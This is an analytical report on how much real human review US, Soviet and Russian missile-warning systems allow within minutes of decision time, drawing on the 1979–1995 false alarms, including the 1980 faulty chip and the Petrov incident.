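# Whether human review of an automated attack warning is real when there are minutes to decide

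## Who reviews a missile warning, and how many minutes do they have?

An early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects missile launches and reports them to a country's military and political leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War, when each feared that the other might destroy its nuclear forces in a surprise attack. The United States and Russia still run theirs day and night. They are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that link warning, leaders and weapons.

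The time a warning gives depends mostly on where the attacking missile starts. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), launched from land, takes about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can start much closer to its target and may arrive in 15 minutes or less. A government that believes the warning can launch on warning, firing its own missiles on sensor evidence before the incoming warheads land, or it can wait out the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive. American documents often call the early option "launch under attack". The National Security Archive (2019), a private research group that publishes declassified records, notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" the same way. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, reserved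 "launch under attack" for a launch after the attack had been confirmed. The United States keeps the option of launching early mainly because missiles in fixed silos cannot move out of the way.

The obvious danger is a false alarm, meaning any warning of attack when no attack is under way. The usual reassurance is that there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve any action based on the system's output. After two false alarms in June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater gave that reassurance in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), concluding that trained people judge the data at every step and that only those people can direct a response. This describes the procedure correctly but leaves open who those people are, what they can see, and how long they have to look.

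### From launch to launch order

The American chain is the best documented. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine in the first minutes of flight and compare it with recorded signatures of earlier launches. As Hart and Goldwater explain, other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signals. Engineers therefore have to make the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the crews with irrelevant detections, and no setting achieves both perfectly. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, found the same trade-off in a 2011 rulebook from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of American nuclear forces. The rulebook divides the work into detection (picking a launch out of the background), discrimination (working out whether the missile threatens the United States or its interests) and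 notification (telling the command posts). According to the rulebook, crews can adjust the rate of false reports but never bring it to zero.

Coastal radars should then detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch. The large radars in Alaska, Greenland and England detect ICBMs later, because the missiles must first rise above the horizon. The rule is that nobody should believe an attack warning until both satellites and radars show the attack. Officials call this "dual phenomenology" (the "two-sensor check" in this report).

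The check requires sensors that use different physics, although a second satellite would be simpler, because two sensors of the same type can make the same mistake. Sunlight glinting off cloud may set off a false alarm in an infrared detector, but it produces no radar echo. In October 1979 a coastal radar mistook an old rocket body, low in its orbit and about to fall, for a submarine launch, but a dead rocket has no burning engine for a satellite to detect. *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a McDonnell Douglas study for the US arms control agency, called the chance of matching false alarms from both types of sensor infinitesimal. That estimate covers only the sensors, and the check gives much less protection against errors in the computers and communication lines that carry the data from both.

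In 1980 the data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command, and to three other command posts: the Pentagon's, the Pentagon's alternate, and Strategic Air Command's, whose nuclear role STRATCOM later took over. All four received the satellite and main coastal radar data directly, but the northern radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and passed on the result. For an ICBM attack, the other three posts could therefore examine the satellite data themselves but had to rely on NORAD's analysis for the radar half of the check.

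When something suspicious appeared, the posts held a conference call at one of three levels. In a missile display conference, the duty officers compared their information, and the call ended when the NORAD commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If a threat looked possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could also order early protective steps. The last level, the missile attack conference, added the President. Nobody had ever convened one when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980. The names have since changed (the 2011 rulebook lists National Event and National Threat conferences), but the practice of escalating from duty officers to leaders remains.

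On that last call, the President hears an assessment of the attack from the defence secretary, the Chairman and other advisers, and the STRATCOM commander explains the options for retaliation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A military aide carries those options in a briefcase called the "football". Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied the launch system for decades, describes the next steps in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018). Officers in the Pentagon war room listen in and begin drafting the order before the President has finished talking. They check the President's identity against a code card, which takes seconds, and send the crews a message shorter than a tweet. Crews in the underground launch centres can complete their checklist in a little over a minute, and nobody can recall the missiles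 after launch.

### What each reviewer can see and stop

Three people in this chain review the warning in a serious sense: the console operator, the commander who assesses the threat, and the national leader.

The console operator works closest to the evidence and can look at the signal itself, consider whether the sensor is behaving normally, and decide whether to release a report. Blair writes that the early-warning crews at two air bases have three minutes from the first sensor reports to give a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under attack. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives a single operator less than two minutes, though in a fictional scene built on open sources. An operator who holds back a report stops only that station's contribution, since other posts may be looking at the same satellite feed.

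The rules also treat the operator's possible mistakes differently. Hayes quotes definitions from the regional branch, which warns troops in a regional war and shares satellites with the strategic system. A crew that fails to release a valid missile report has committed a "mission failure", while one that releases a false report sends a cancellation and explains. In peacetime the operator must take two separate actions to send a report, as a guard against slips, but in a crisis the site commander may cut that to one. The regional branch deliberately accepts more false reports in exchange for speed, and the strategic branch has stricter standards, so these rules are limited evidence about strategic operators. They do suggest that an operator is likely to fear missing a real missile more than reporting a false one.

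The commander of NORAD has a wider view, which takes in all the sensors side by side, the analysts' opinion, and the state of the world that morning. The assessment is supposed to consider that a massive strike is less believable in a time of calm than in the middle of a war. The commander cannot order a nuclear launch but can end a false alarm before it reaches the President, and past American alarms have ended at this stage. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) write that officers correctly identified every past false missile warning before it became a presidential decision about using nuclear weapons. Congress ordered the study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research centre.

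Blair agrees that no Cold War alarm reached the President, but he says the spread of missile testing in Asia and Iran has since changed the practice. By his account, STRATCOM now runs its own notification channel alongside NORAD's and tries to start the notification process early, sometimes before anyone has confirmed an attack or even before the missile has launched. As a result, he says, presidents have several times heard about threats that were still ambiguous. He cites no document for this. It doesn't strictly contradict Chambers and colleagues, since a president can be told about a launch without being asked for a decision. But if Blair is right, the commander now lets more ambiguous warnings through to give the President more time.

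The national leader has the most power over the outcome but the poorest view of the evidence, and only a few minutes to talk with the people who can check the warning. Chambers and colleagues say that in the tightest cases the assessment would probably arrive by voice or video call, without the analysis and visual aids that support other presidential decisions under pressure. The President can question the assessment and decline to act, and in the American system nobody else can authorise a launch, but the President is reviewing a colleague's conclusion rather than the evidence itself. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents key advisers often failed to join the call in time, and that sometimes only the President and the head of STRATCOM were on the line.

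### The time budget

Before the first warning system was finished, people were already arguing about whether it would give leaders enough time. Its northern radars were expected to give about 15 minutes' notice of an ICBM attack. A National Security Council study written before the radars were working said this was hardly enough for leaders to assess the situation, decide and pass on an order. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assured a senator that 15 minutes would cover the assessment, an emergency conference with the President, the order, and the take-off of the alert bombers and some of the missiles. Neither claim was based on measurements. The National Security Archive has published both documents.

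The calculation itself is a subtraction:

decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + convening and briefing + transmission + launch and escape)

A missile that has left its silo is still easy to destroy while its engines burn. The McDonnell Douglas engineers worried that Soviet submarines would explode warheads one after another high above the American missile fields to kill the Minuteman ICBMs as they climbed, a tactic they called "pindown". They therefore counted a launch as successful only once the missile had got clear, which they estimated would take roughly 150 seconds of flight.

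The table below gives times in minutes. Every entry has a published source except the time for convening, which has no settled figure and rests on the generous assumption that everyone picks up the phone at once.

| Step | ICBM attack | Submarine attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | Blair |
| Satellite detection and report | 2 | 2 | McDonnell Douglas |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 | Blair |
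| Convening the call | 0 | 0 | Assumption |
| Briefing the President (shortest case) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Blair |
| Preparing and sending the order | 2 | 2 | Blair |
| Launch of all silo missiles | 3 | 3 | Blair |
| Escape | 2.5 | 2.5 | McDonnell Douglas |
| Left for the decision | 17 | 2 | Subtraction |

The entries come from different decades, so the totals are rough. The last three steps add up to seven and a half minutes. As an independent check, a 1975 report from the RAND think tank, also in the National Security Archive's collection, puts Minuteman missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after the President's decision.

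The table gives the President 17 minutes, more than any published estimate, probably because it relies on satellite warning alone. According to McDonnell Douglas, the northern radars' warning reaches NORAD 12 to 15 minutes after launch, compared with two minutes for the satellites' warning. If the commander follows the two-sensor check and waits for radar, the President has only four to seven minutes. Staff can save three minutes by doing their assessment during the wait, which would give the President seven to ten. In an ICBM attack, confirming the warning with a second sensor can therefore take longer than any other step.

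A submarine attack would leave almost no time for review. The coastal radars of 1971 needed about 200 seconds to produce a warning, and waiting for them would cut the two minutes for a decision to about 40 seconds. The same engineers calculated that Soviet submarine missiles on a low, flat path could reach the silos in 10 to 12 minutes. In that case the American missiles could not get clear even if the President decided immediately on satellite evidence alone. Washington is nearer the coast than the silos are, so the President might have even less time.

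Some of the entries are largely choices rather than engineering limits. In 1971 the order took four minutes to prepare and send, and the launch crews took another 11. With two minutes for satellite warning (the satellites were still entering service) and nearly three for the whole powered flight, these steps took about 20 of the 30 minutes, not counting any time for leaders to think. The Air Force had set the crews' 11 minutes, up from an original standard of six, so that the slowest crew could finish its preparations before any crew fired.

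Convening the leadership could easily take longer than everything else. The McDonnell Douglas engineers thought that after a complete surprise, just assembling the leaders and establishing who was in charge might take hours. They also pointed to evidence that the sensor chain leaves out. An attacker serious about destroying the silos would have to hit bomber bases and command centres in the first minutes, so real explosions would probably confirm the warning before the ICBM deadline. Fifteen minutes without explosions should therefore count heavily against a warning of such an attack. But this evidence only helps a leader who is alive and still in communication, and an attacker would have put Washington near the top of the target list.

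### Why the estimates run from two minutes to twelve

Published figures for the President's share of the time vary by a factor of about five. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, by the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, gives the President two to three minutes at best. An earlier version of his timeline, made with Dave Schmerler, allowed four, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Counting down to midnight with the president* (2016). Blair puts the figure at six or less, the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft (2021) at under seven, and the Congressional Research Service at under ten. The highest figure, "at most twelve", appears in Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* and comes from a 2012 report by the disarmament group Global Zero.

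Lewis put his name to both the lowest and the highest figures, and Blair's figure is half that of Global Zero, which he co-founded, so the differences don't reflect a split between hawks and doves. Each figure is also an upper limit ("at best", "or less", "under", "at most"), so a president getting only three minutes would be consistent with all of them.

The estimates differ partly because each author counts different things as the President's time. The Congressional Research Service includes absorbing the information and reviewing the options as well as deciding. Blair starts his six minutes after the STRATCOM briefing, which he says may shrink to 30 seconds. Lewis subtracts the time others need to rule out a false alarm and counts only the time the President has to weigh options. Both Lewis and the Congressional Research Service could be right if a president spent seven minutes on the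 phone and had three of them to think.

The rest comes from the other entries. Brown and Lewis allow two minutes for launching ICBMs, Falcone and colleagues say planners assumed at least five, and RAND allows seven, including the climb to altitude. This one term varies by five minutes, which is more than Lewis's whole remainder. The standard of evidence also matters. If radar must confirm the attack, the table yields four to seven minutes, close to the figures of Lewis and Schmerler, Blair, and Responsible Statecraft. With overlapping assessment, it yields seven to ten minutes, close to the Congressional Research Service's figure. The match may be partly luck, since the radar timing dates from 1971, but it suggests that most of these numbers include the two-sensor check, and that a president willing to act on satellites alone would have more time but weaker evidence.

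The exact figure probably matters less than the dispute implies for judging whether human review is real. A president could have a proper conversation in twelve minutes but not in two, and in either case could not go back to the sensors the way the operator and the commander can.

### Does the President have a deadline at all?

Chambers and colleagues object to the familiar picture of a conveyor belt from warning to briefing to launch. They argue that officials would go back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, and that each new piece of information would change which options made sense. In their account, a nuclear order is one possible result but not the default, and a president can take as much time as he or she needs. The Congressional Research Service reports a similar argument from defenders of the present system, who add that presidents and advisers would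 be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack.

No missile launches itself when the countdown reaches zero, although countdown graphics can give that impression. Zero marks the end of the chance to fire the silo missiles (ICBMs) before they are hit. The submarines at sea survive, and so would any bombers already in the air. Chambers and colleagues argue that the pressure to use the ICBMs in time would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely.

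But a serious false alarm would imitate exactly that case. Chambers and colleagues concede that the President would then have "a limited number of minutes", and that the conference system is designed to let him or her decide quickly. They and Blair disagree mainly about how much pressure the procedure puts on the President to launch. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that in practice the military had built a system to drive the President "invariably" towards launching under attack. Officers call this "jamming" the President, and Blair maintained in 2018 that exercises still featured it. A year later Chambers and colleagues reported that the conference scripts had become more conversational and less like an interrogation, and that training focused less on a single enormous attack.

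Both sides had reasons to favor their own conclusions. Blair was campaigning to abolish launch on warning, and the IDA team was working under contract to the Pentagon and relied on interviews it could not attribute. Butler's testimony is more specific than anything on the other side, though it describes an older system. It seems that a president is free to wait, and that in the worst case the people on the line would be telling him or her, minute by minute, what would soon be lost by waiting.

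### Other nuclear states

Russia has about as little time as the United States, since American ICBMs also arrive in half an hour or less. When a Soviet satellite wrongly reported an American launch in 1983, officials had 23 minutes to decide whether to retaliate, according to Connecticut Public's *In Renewed Focus On Nuclear Deterrence, Nonproliferation Expert Recalls A Close Call* (2016). That figure covers the whole chain, so it is comparable to the 25 minutes that Falcone and colleagues leave for everything except the launch, not to Lewis's two or three. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet planners at first set launch on warning aside because their sensors were too poor to support it, then moved towards it as the sensors improved. Moscow also worried more than Washington about losing its leaders in a first strike, so it built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that went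 into service in 1985. After such a strike, Perimeter was meant to pass on the order to retaliate by launching rockets that broadcast it to the surviving missiles. This makes the early decision less urgent, since retaliation no longer depends on the leader deciding within minutes. Lewis and Tertrais stress in *Pressing the Button* (2019) that someone has to switch Perimeter on and that a person stays in the decision loop even then.

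Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. It has no silo missiles that must launch and escape before an attack arrives, so a prime minister has no comparable reason to decide before the warheads land. A strike on London would still threaten the prime minister, and many nuclear states have rules for passing authority to someone else because of this kind of risk.

The other nuclear states publish little about timing, so Lewis and Tertrais compare who takes part in the decision. France, like Russia and the United States, gives the decision to one elected president. Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel lean towards collective decisions, even where the prime minister alone has the legal authority. China's process was thought to be collective too, though Lewis and Tertrais doubt that it still is under Xi Jinping. Having more participants creates more chances for someone to doubt a warning,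 but it also means more people to contact. The delay would matter most for India and Pakistan, because they share a border and a missile from one to the other would travel a much shorter distance than one crossing the Arctic.

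## What did people do when the computers reported an attack that was not happening?

Six false alarms between 1960 and 1995 show how people have used the minutes they had to decide. Four came from American systems and two from Soviet or Russian ones. Officials wrote memos about the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 within hours or days. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian alarms rest mostly on one officer's interviews, one president's remark and technical analysis by outsiders, so claims about them deserve less confidence.

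### Thule, October 1960

In October 1960 the radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon. A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return, and an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. The equipment presumably matched the late echo to a more recent pulse and so placed the moon much closer than it was.

A real attack would have left about 15 minutes. The crews had no warning satellite to consult, because the first one was launched ten years later. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), people quickly understood that the report was false. The Archive draws on a once top-secret history of American command and warning systems, which the Institute for Defense Analyses completed in 1975. The Archive's summary mentions no precautions.

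### Mount Hebo, 3 October 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command post telephoned Colonel William Odom and put him on a threat assessment conference. Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, one of three on the West Coast, had reported a missile launched from a submarine. NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence" in the system. Later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski how chilling it was to wonder what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes".

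The officers on the line looked for a second radar that had detected the same missile, but found none. Odom thought the Pentagon duty officer should strictly have started a higher-level call by then, with Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The duty officer considered it but held off, because no other radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was already passing. Odom mentioned no other precautions, and he didn't list the predicted target among the reasons for doubt, although the radar had placed it 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast.

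Odom took some comfort in knowing that the White House switchboard could have connected the President instantly. But he added that the President would then have had only uncertain data, and nobody could have made a confident decision based on it.

The cause is less settled than the official explanation suggests. Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body falling out of a low orbit. But *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979), written two days after the event, had reported that investigators found no malfunction and thought a falling Soviet object was becoming a less likely cause. It also reported that the radar's software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. The senators didn't explain what changed the investigators' minds. A falling object is still a reasonable guess, because another radar had reported one a few weeks earlier, also with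 "high confidence".

### The test data at NORAD, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November, computers at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate command post displayed a massive Soviet strike, according to *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, by the MIT analyst Forden. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles displayed at 1,400. More than 200 of them appeared to come from submarines, and those would have left 15 minutes or less before the first explosions.

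The attack looked real because it came from a simulation designed to resemble one. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD was testing new warning software with a simulated world war that was supposed to stay on an off-line backup system. The simulation somehow crossed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, and many accounts still repeat this, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion.

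Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a memo for Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was spurious and properly began their alert procedures. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon had noticed details that would have been impossible in a real mass attack. They received data directly from some of the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version. The satellites and radars were working normally, and they showed no launches and no submarine missiles, respectively. NORAD's own staff began to find the same inconsistencies after about a minute.

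Some forces moved before anyone had finished checking. At least ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would run a nuclear war, also took off, but without the President on board. Launch crews in the Minuteman fields received a preliminary warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that bomber crews went to their planes. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and nobody ordered the nuclear forces to a higher state of alert. Brown was writing to reassure, but he wrote within two weeks to a president who could have checked, so his version is probably the safer one to rely on for this point.

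A threat assessment conference decided that there was no attack. Brown reported that this took less than six minutes from the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data, which ran for three minutes. The two accounts may count from different moments. Brown concluded that the episode gave "considerable reassurance" about human control of the system.

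### The faulty chip, June 1980

The alarms of June 1980 are the best case for studying human review, because the officers quickly recognized that they were false and the alert continued anyway. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the sequence on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He compared the Senate report, Brown's memos and Budura's NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The sources disagree in places, and the NORAD paper's times are in an unexplained time zone, so Podvig took the minutes from that paper and the hour from the Senate report.

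The fault first appeared on 28 May, when the SAC display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and, at nearly the same time, the alternate command post showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault returned six days later.

| Eastern time, 3 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:21 | The Pentagon display shows missiles that pose no threat, then clears within seconds |
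| 02:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200; SAC phones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller orders alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports all clear |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon display shows 200 submarine missiles |
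| 02:39 | The Pentagon duty officer convenes a missile display conference; soon afterwards a display shows 220 ICBMs that have already landed |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD issues a formal "no" |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |
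| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Only Hart and Goldwater mention the phone call at 02:25. If it took place, SAC started its engines after NORAD had told it that no sensor had detected a launch.

The order to alert the bombers was less alarming than it looks, because it didn't depend on anyone believing the warning. SAC had once kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock, but by 1980 they waited on the ground, where a submarine missile could destroy them before they took off. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the bombers' alert status therefore had to rise on any missile warning, "however unlikely" it might later turn out to be. Hart and Goldwater reported that the duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack. For those first two minutes, the response would have been the same whether the attack was real or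 not.

The officers did use their judgement on the question of whether an attack was under way. Air Force personnel told the senators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

1. None of the sensors had detected any missiles.
2. The display of data from NORAD followed no logical pattern or sequence that a real launch would produce.
3. The command posts were receiving significantly different indications from one another.

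Brown put the time at two or three minutes. In an earlier U.S. Defense Department memo, *False Missile Alert* (1980), he wrote that the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's totals.

The numbers jumped about and differed between command posts because the equipment was failing at random. If it had sent every post the same steady and believable count, only the first of the three reasons, the missing sensor detections, would have remained. The test data of November 1979 had produced almost exactly that picture, and the missing detections were enough to show that it was false.

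The timing on the display was also inconsistent. The count of 2,020 ICBMs at 02:31 had supposedly come from the northern radars, which detect a missile many minutes after launch, so the satellites should have detected the engines of all 2,020 long before. By about 02:40 the display listed 220 warheads as having already struck the United States, while the command posts were still talking to one another by telephone.

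### Why the alert lasted half an hour

Part of the explanation may be that NORAD couldn't see the warning it was denying. Its computers analysed the sensor data correctly, but the device that turned the results into messages for the other command posts was faulty. NORAD's own screen got its data by a different route and never showed the false missiles, and Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD couldn't see what it was transmitting. An officer there could truthfully say that the sensors were clear but couldn't explain the 200 missiles on SAC's screen. Three minutes after NORAD's all clear, a different false attack appeared.

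The duty officer's decision to call the higher conference at 02:49 is harder to explain. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the purpose was to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous. He asks why closing the matter required a more senior call if every command post was convinced that the data were false, and why nobody closed it earlier. Brown told Carter that the conference requested a NORAD assessment, but according to NORAD's chronology, NORAD had already given one nine minutes earlier.

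Pacific Command also launched its airborne command post as a precaution because a threat assessment conference had convened, and the aircraft stayed up for several hours. The President's command aircraft near Washington had started to move much earlier, on the first report of submarine-launched missiles. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, it had taxied into position for take-off when the watch officer saw that the threat had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens and told the crew to hold.

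Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same controllers could have handled a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. That worry might have kept officers from standing down, because a bad display could be an enemy's doing and so didn't prove that nothing was happening. It is a reason to keep crews near their aircraft, but it does much less to justify the thirty minutes of confusion, because the sensors were working and showed no attack throughout.

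Podvig and the senators mostly agree about what happened but differ over what counts as success. Hart and Goldwater think the system worked, because people evaluated the false information correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Podvig looks at how much a screen of random numbers still influenced the officers after they had better evidence, and concludes that they deferred to the checklist too readily. The checklist had no entry for a machine behaving strangely for no known reason, and nobody felt free to add one. The senators seem right on the narrow question of whether a nuclear war was close. But Podvig's point matters more for judging the review, because the alert lasted another half hour after the officers reached the correct conclusion.

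### The same mistake three days later

NORAD then put its computers back into the 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error, and installed software to catch it. On the afternoon of 6 June, SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. Within seconds, the display at the Pentagon showed six and the one at the alternate command post showed 2,020. The new software failed to identify the fault in time.

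The officers resolved this false alarm much faster. The Pentagon convened a missile display conference two minutes after the first display. NORAD gave its formal "no" a minute and a half later, and the call ended after another 30 seconds. Nobody raised the conference to the next level, and the President's command aircraft did not move, as Odom reported that day in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

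SAC, however, sounded its alarm and again sent crews to start their engines. The alert lasted 17 minutes, 13 of them after the conference had ended. The false numbers kept appearing for ten of those 13 minutes, and Podvig suspects SAC was waiting for them to stop. He can see a case for the engine starts on 3 June but finds them hard to defend on 6 June, when the people involved already knew the system was producing false missiles. He is probably right, although SAC's instructions made no exception for equipment with a known fault.

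Investigators traced both alarms to one integrated circuit costing about 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Each message used the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so 000 became 002, 200 or 220.

This accounts for most of the displays, but as Podvig notes, it doesn't explain the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the six of 6 June. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD couldn't make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The chip is still by far the best explanation. Brown's tone had changed since November. On 7 June he wrote that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system", but that the human safeguards had "worked well".

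In January 2025, the U.S. government released another Defense Department memo from that month, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), but withheld the passage on how commands should respond to the next warning.

### Did Brzezinski nearly wake the President?

The best-known story from these months comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA. Gates heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Brzezinski, who knew that the President would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, asked for confirmation. Odom called back and said the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

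Sources disagree on the date of the call. The National Security Archive and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) both give 9 November 1979. The Inter Press Service piece was an early version of an article by the arms control advocate Daryl Kimball, and the version Kimball (2019) published the following month gives 3 June 1980. The television station WTXL reports that Brzezinski himself, in a 2013 interview, gave the date as 19 November 1979 and the first number as 200.

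The November alarm happened in the daytime, so a call in the middle of the night fits the June alarm, which began at 02:25. The numbers 200 and 2,200 also fit June, since a chip that turns zeros into 2s would produce them, while the November screens showed 1,400.

But the dramatic account doesn't fit June very well, because Odom usually heard of an alarm when the threat assessment conference convened. On 3 June it convened at 02:49, after the command posts had already decided the data were false, and lasted eight minutes. The National Security Archive has published Odom's comment on it: "I monitored the call last night – eerie".

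Documents from the time give the story little support. Vance (1979), then secretary of state, passed Carter a complaint from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, about press reports that no responsible American official had heard about the November alarm. The Archive suspects that officials had hidden Brzezinski's call from reporters, which is possible, but the covering note Odom drafted for Brzezinski to send Carter that month doesn't mention a call either.

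Odom probably woke Brzezinski one night, most likely on 3 June 1980, but the last-minute timing may have been exaggerated in later retellings. Even if every detail is true, Brzezinski could check the warning only by asking Odom to phone back. Gates also wrote that Brzezinski was already convinced the United States had to hit back.

### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. A new satellite system had reported the launch of an American ICBM. Four more reports followed. Petrov's centre had to validate such warnings before they went to the main Soviet early-warning command.

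The satellite was working as its designers intended. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that it viewed the American missile fields from the side, along the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds would have to pass through a lot of air, which absorbs the wavelengths the detector used. That night the Sun, the satellite and the fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up, and high clouds, above most of the absorbing air, probably reflected sunlight straight into the detector. The system reported further launches as different clouds caught the light. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits the fact that the Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite at a different angle the next year.

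Petrov had little to check the report against. The ground radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were meant to extend that to 30. By those figures, no radar could have confirmed or ruled out the attack for roughly the first half of the missiles' flight.

Petrov's superiors had repeatedly told him that an American attack would be massive. He decided that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and he took no action. Investigators later tried to blame the incident on human error, and Petrov believed they wanted a scapegoat for hardware that had gone into service too early.

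How much depended on Petrov is uncertain. In Forden's telling, he refused to pass the alert to his superiors, which makes him the only person between the false alarm and the Soviet leadership. Forden and colleagues are more cautious. Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff was telephoning him for information, so the system may have sent the warnings up automatically. It is also unclear who could have authorised a launch at the time. If the General Staff already had the reports, Petrov was advising people who could also have waited for the radars. His judgement still mattered, because they would have found a validated warning much harder to dismiss. But he alone prevented a war only if everyone above him would have acted on a report of five missiles from a satellite system they had barely begun to use. Forden himself suggests that the Soviet command may have been unwilling to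 do so.

Petrov's reasoning was sound given what he had been told, but it depended on luck. If the sunlight, clouds and faulty design had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the false warning would have looked like the attack he had learned to expect. Forden points out that the Soviet Union might then have fired.

### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. They had sent out notice of the launch beforehand. On Russian radar, the rocket closely resembled an American Trident missile launched from a submarine.

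Forden and colleagues compared the Black Brant's flight with a Trident's. The Black Brant's first two stages fell away too low for the radars to detect. The third burned out below the radar horizon but coasted up into view, trailing behind the rocket much as a Trident's spent first stage would. The fourth stage then matched the speed and height of a Trident on its second stage, and the rocket dropped its nosecone at about the same point as a Trident would.

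The rocket was flying away from Russia, but that did not rule out an attack, because it also crossed the path that ICBMs from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A single Trident missile there could have set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to blind the Russian radars just before the main attack. Missiles launched from submarines in the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected them.

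In 1995 Russian satellites still monitored the American missile fields around the clock, and they would have shown independently that no ICBMs had left their silos. They couldn't monitor the oceans, and the radars left a gap towards the Pacific, so nobody in Moscow could rule out a wider submarine attack in the same way. That may be why the Russians, according to later reports, tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, before ending the alert.

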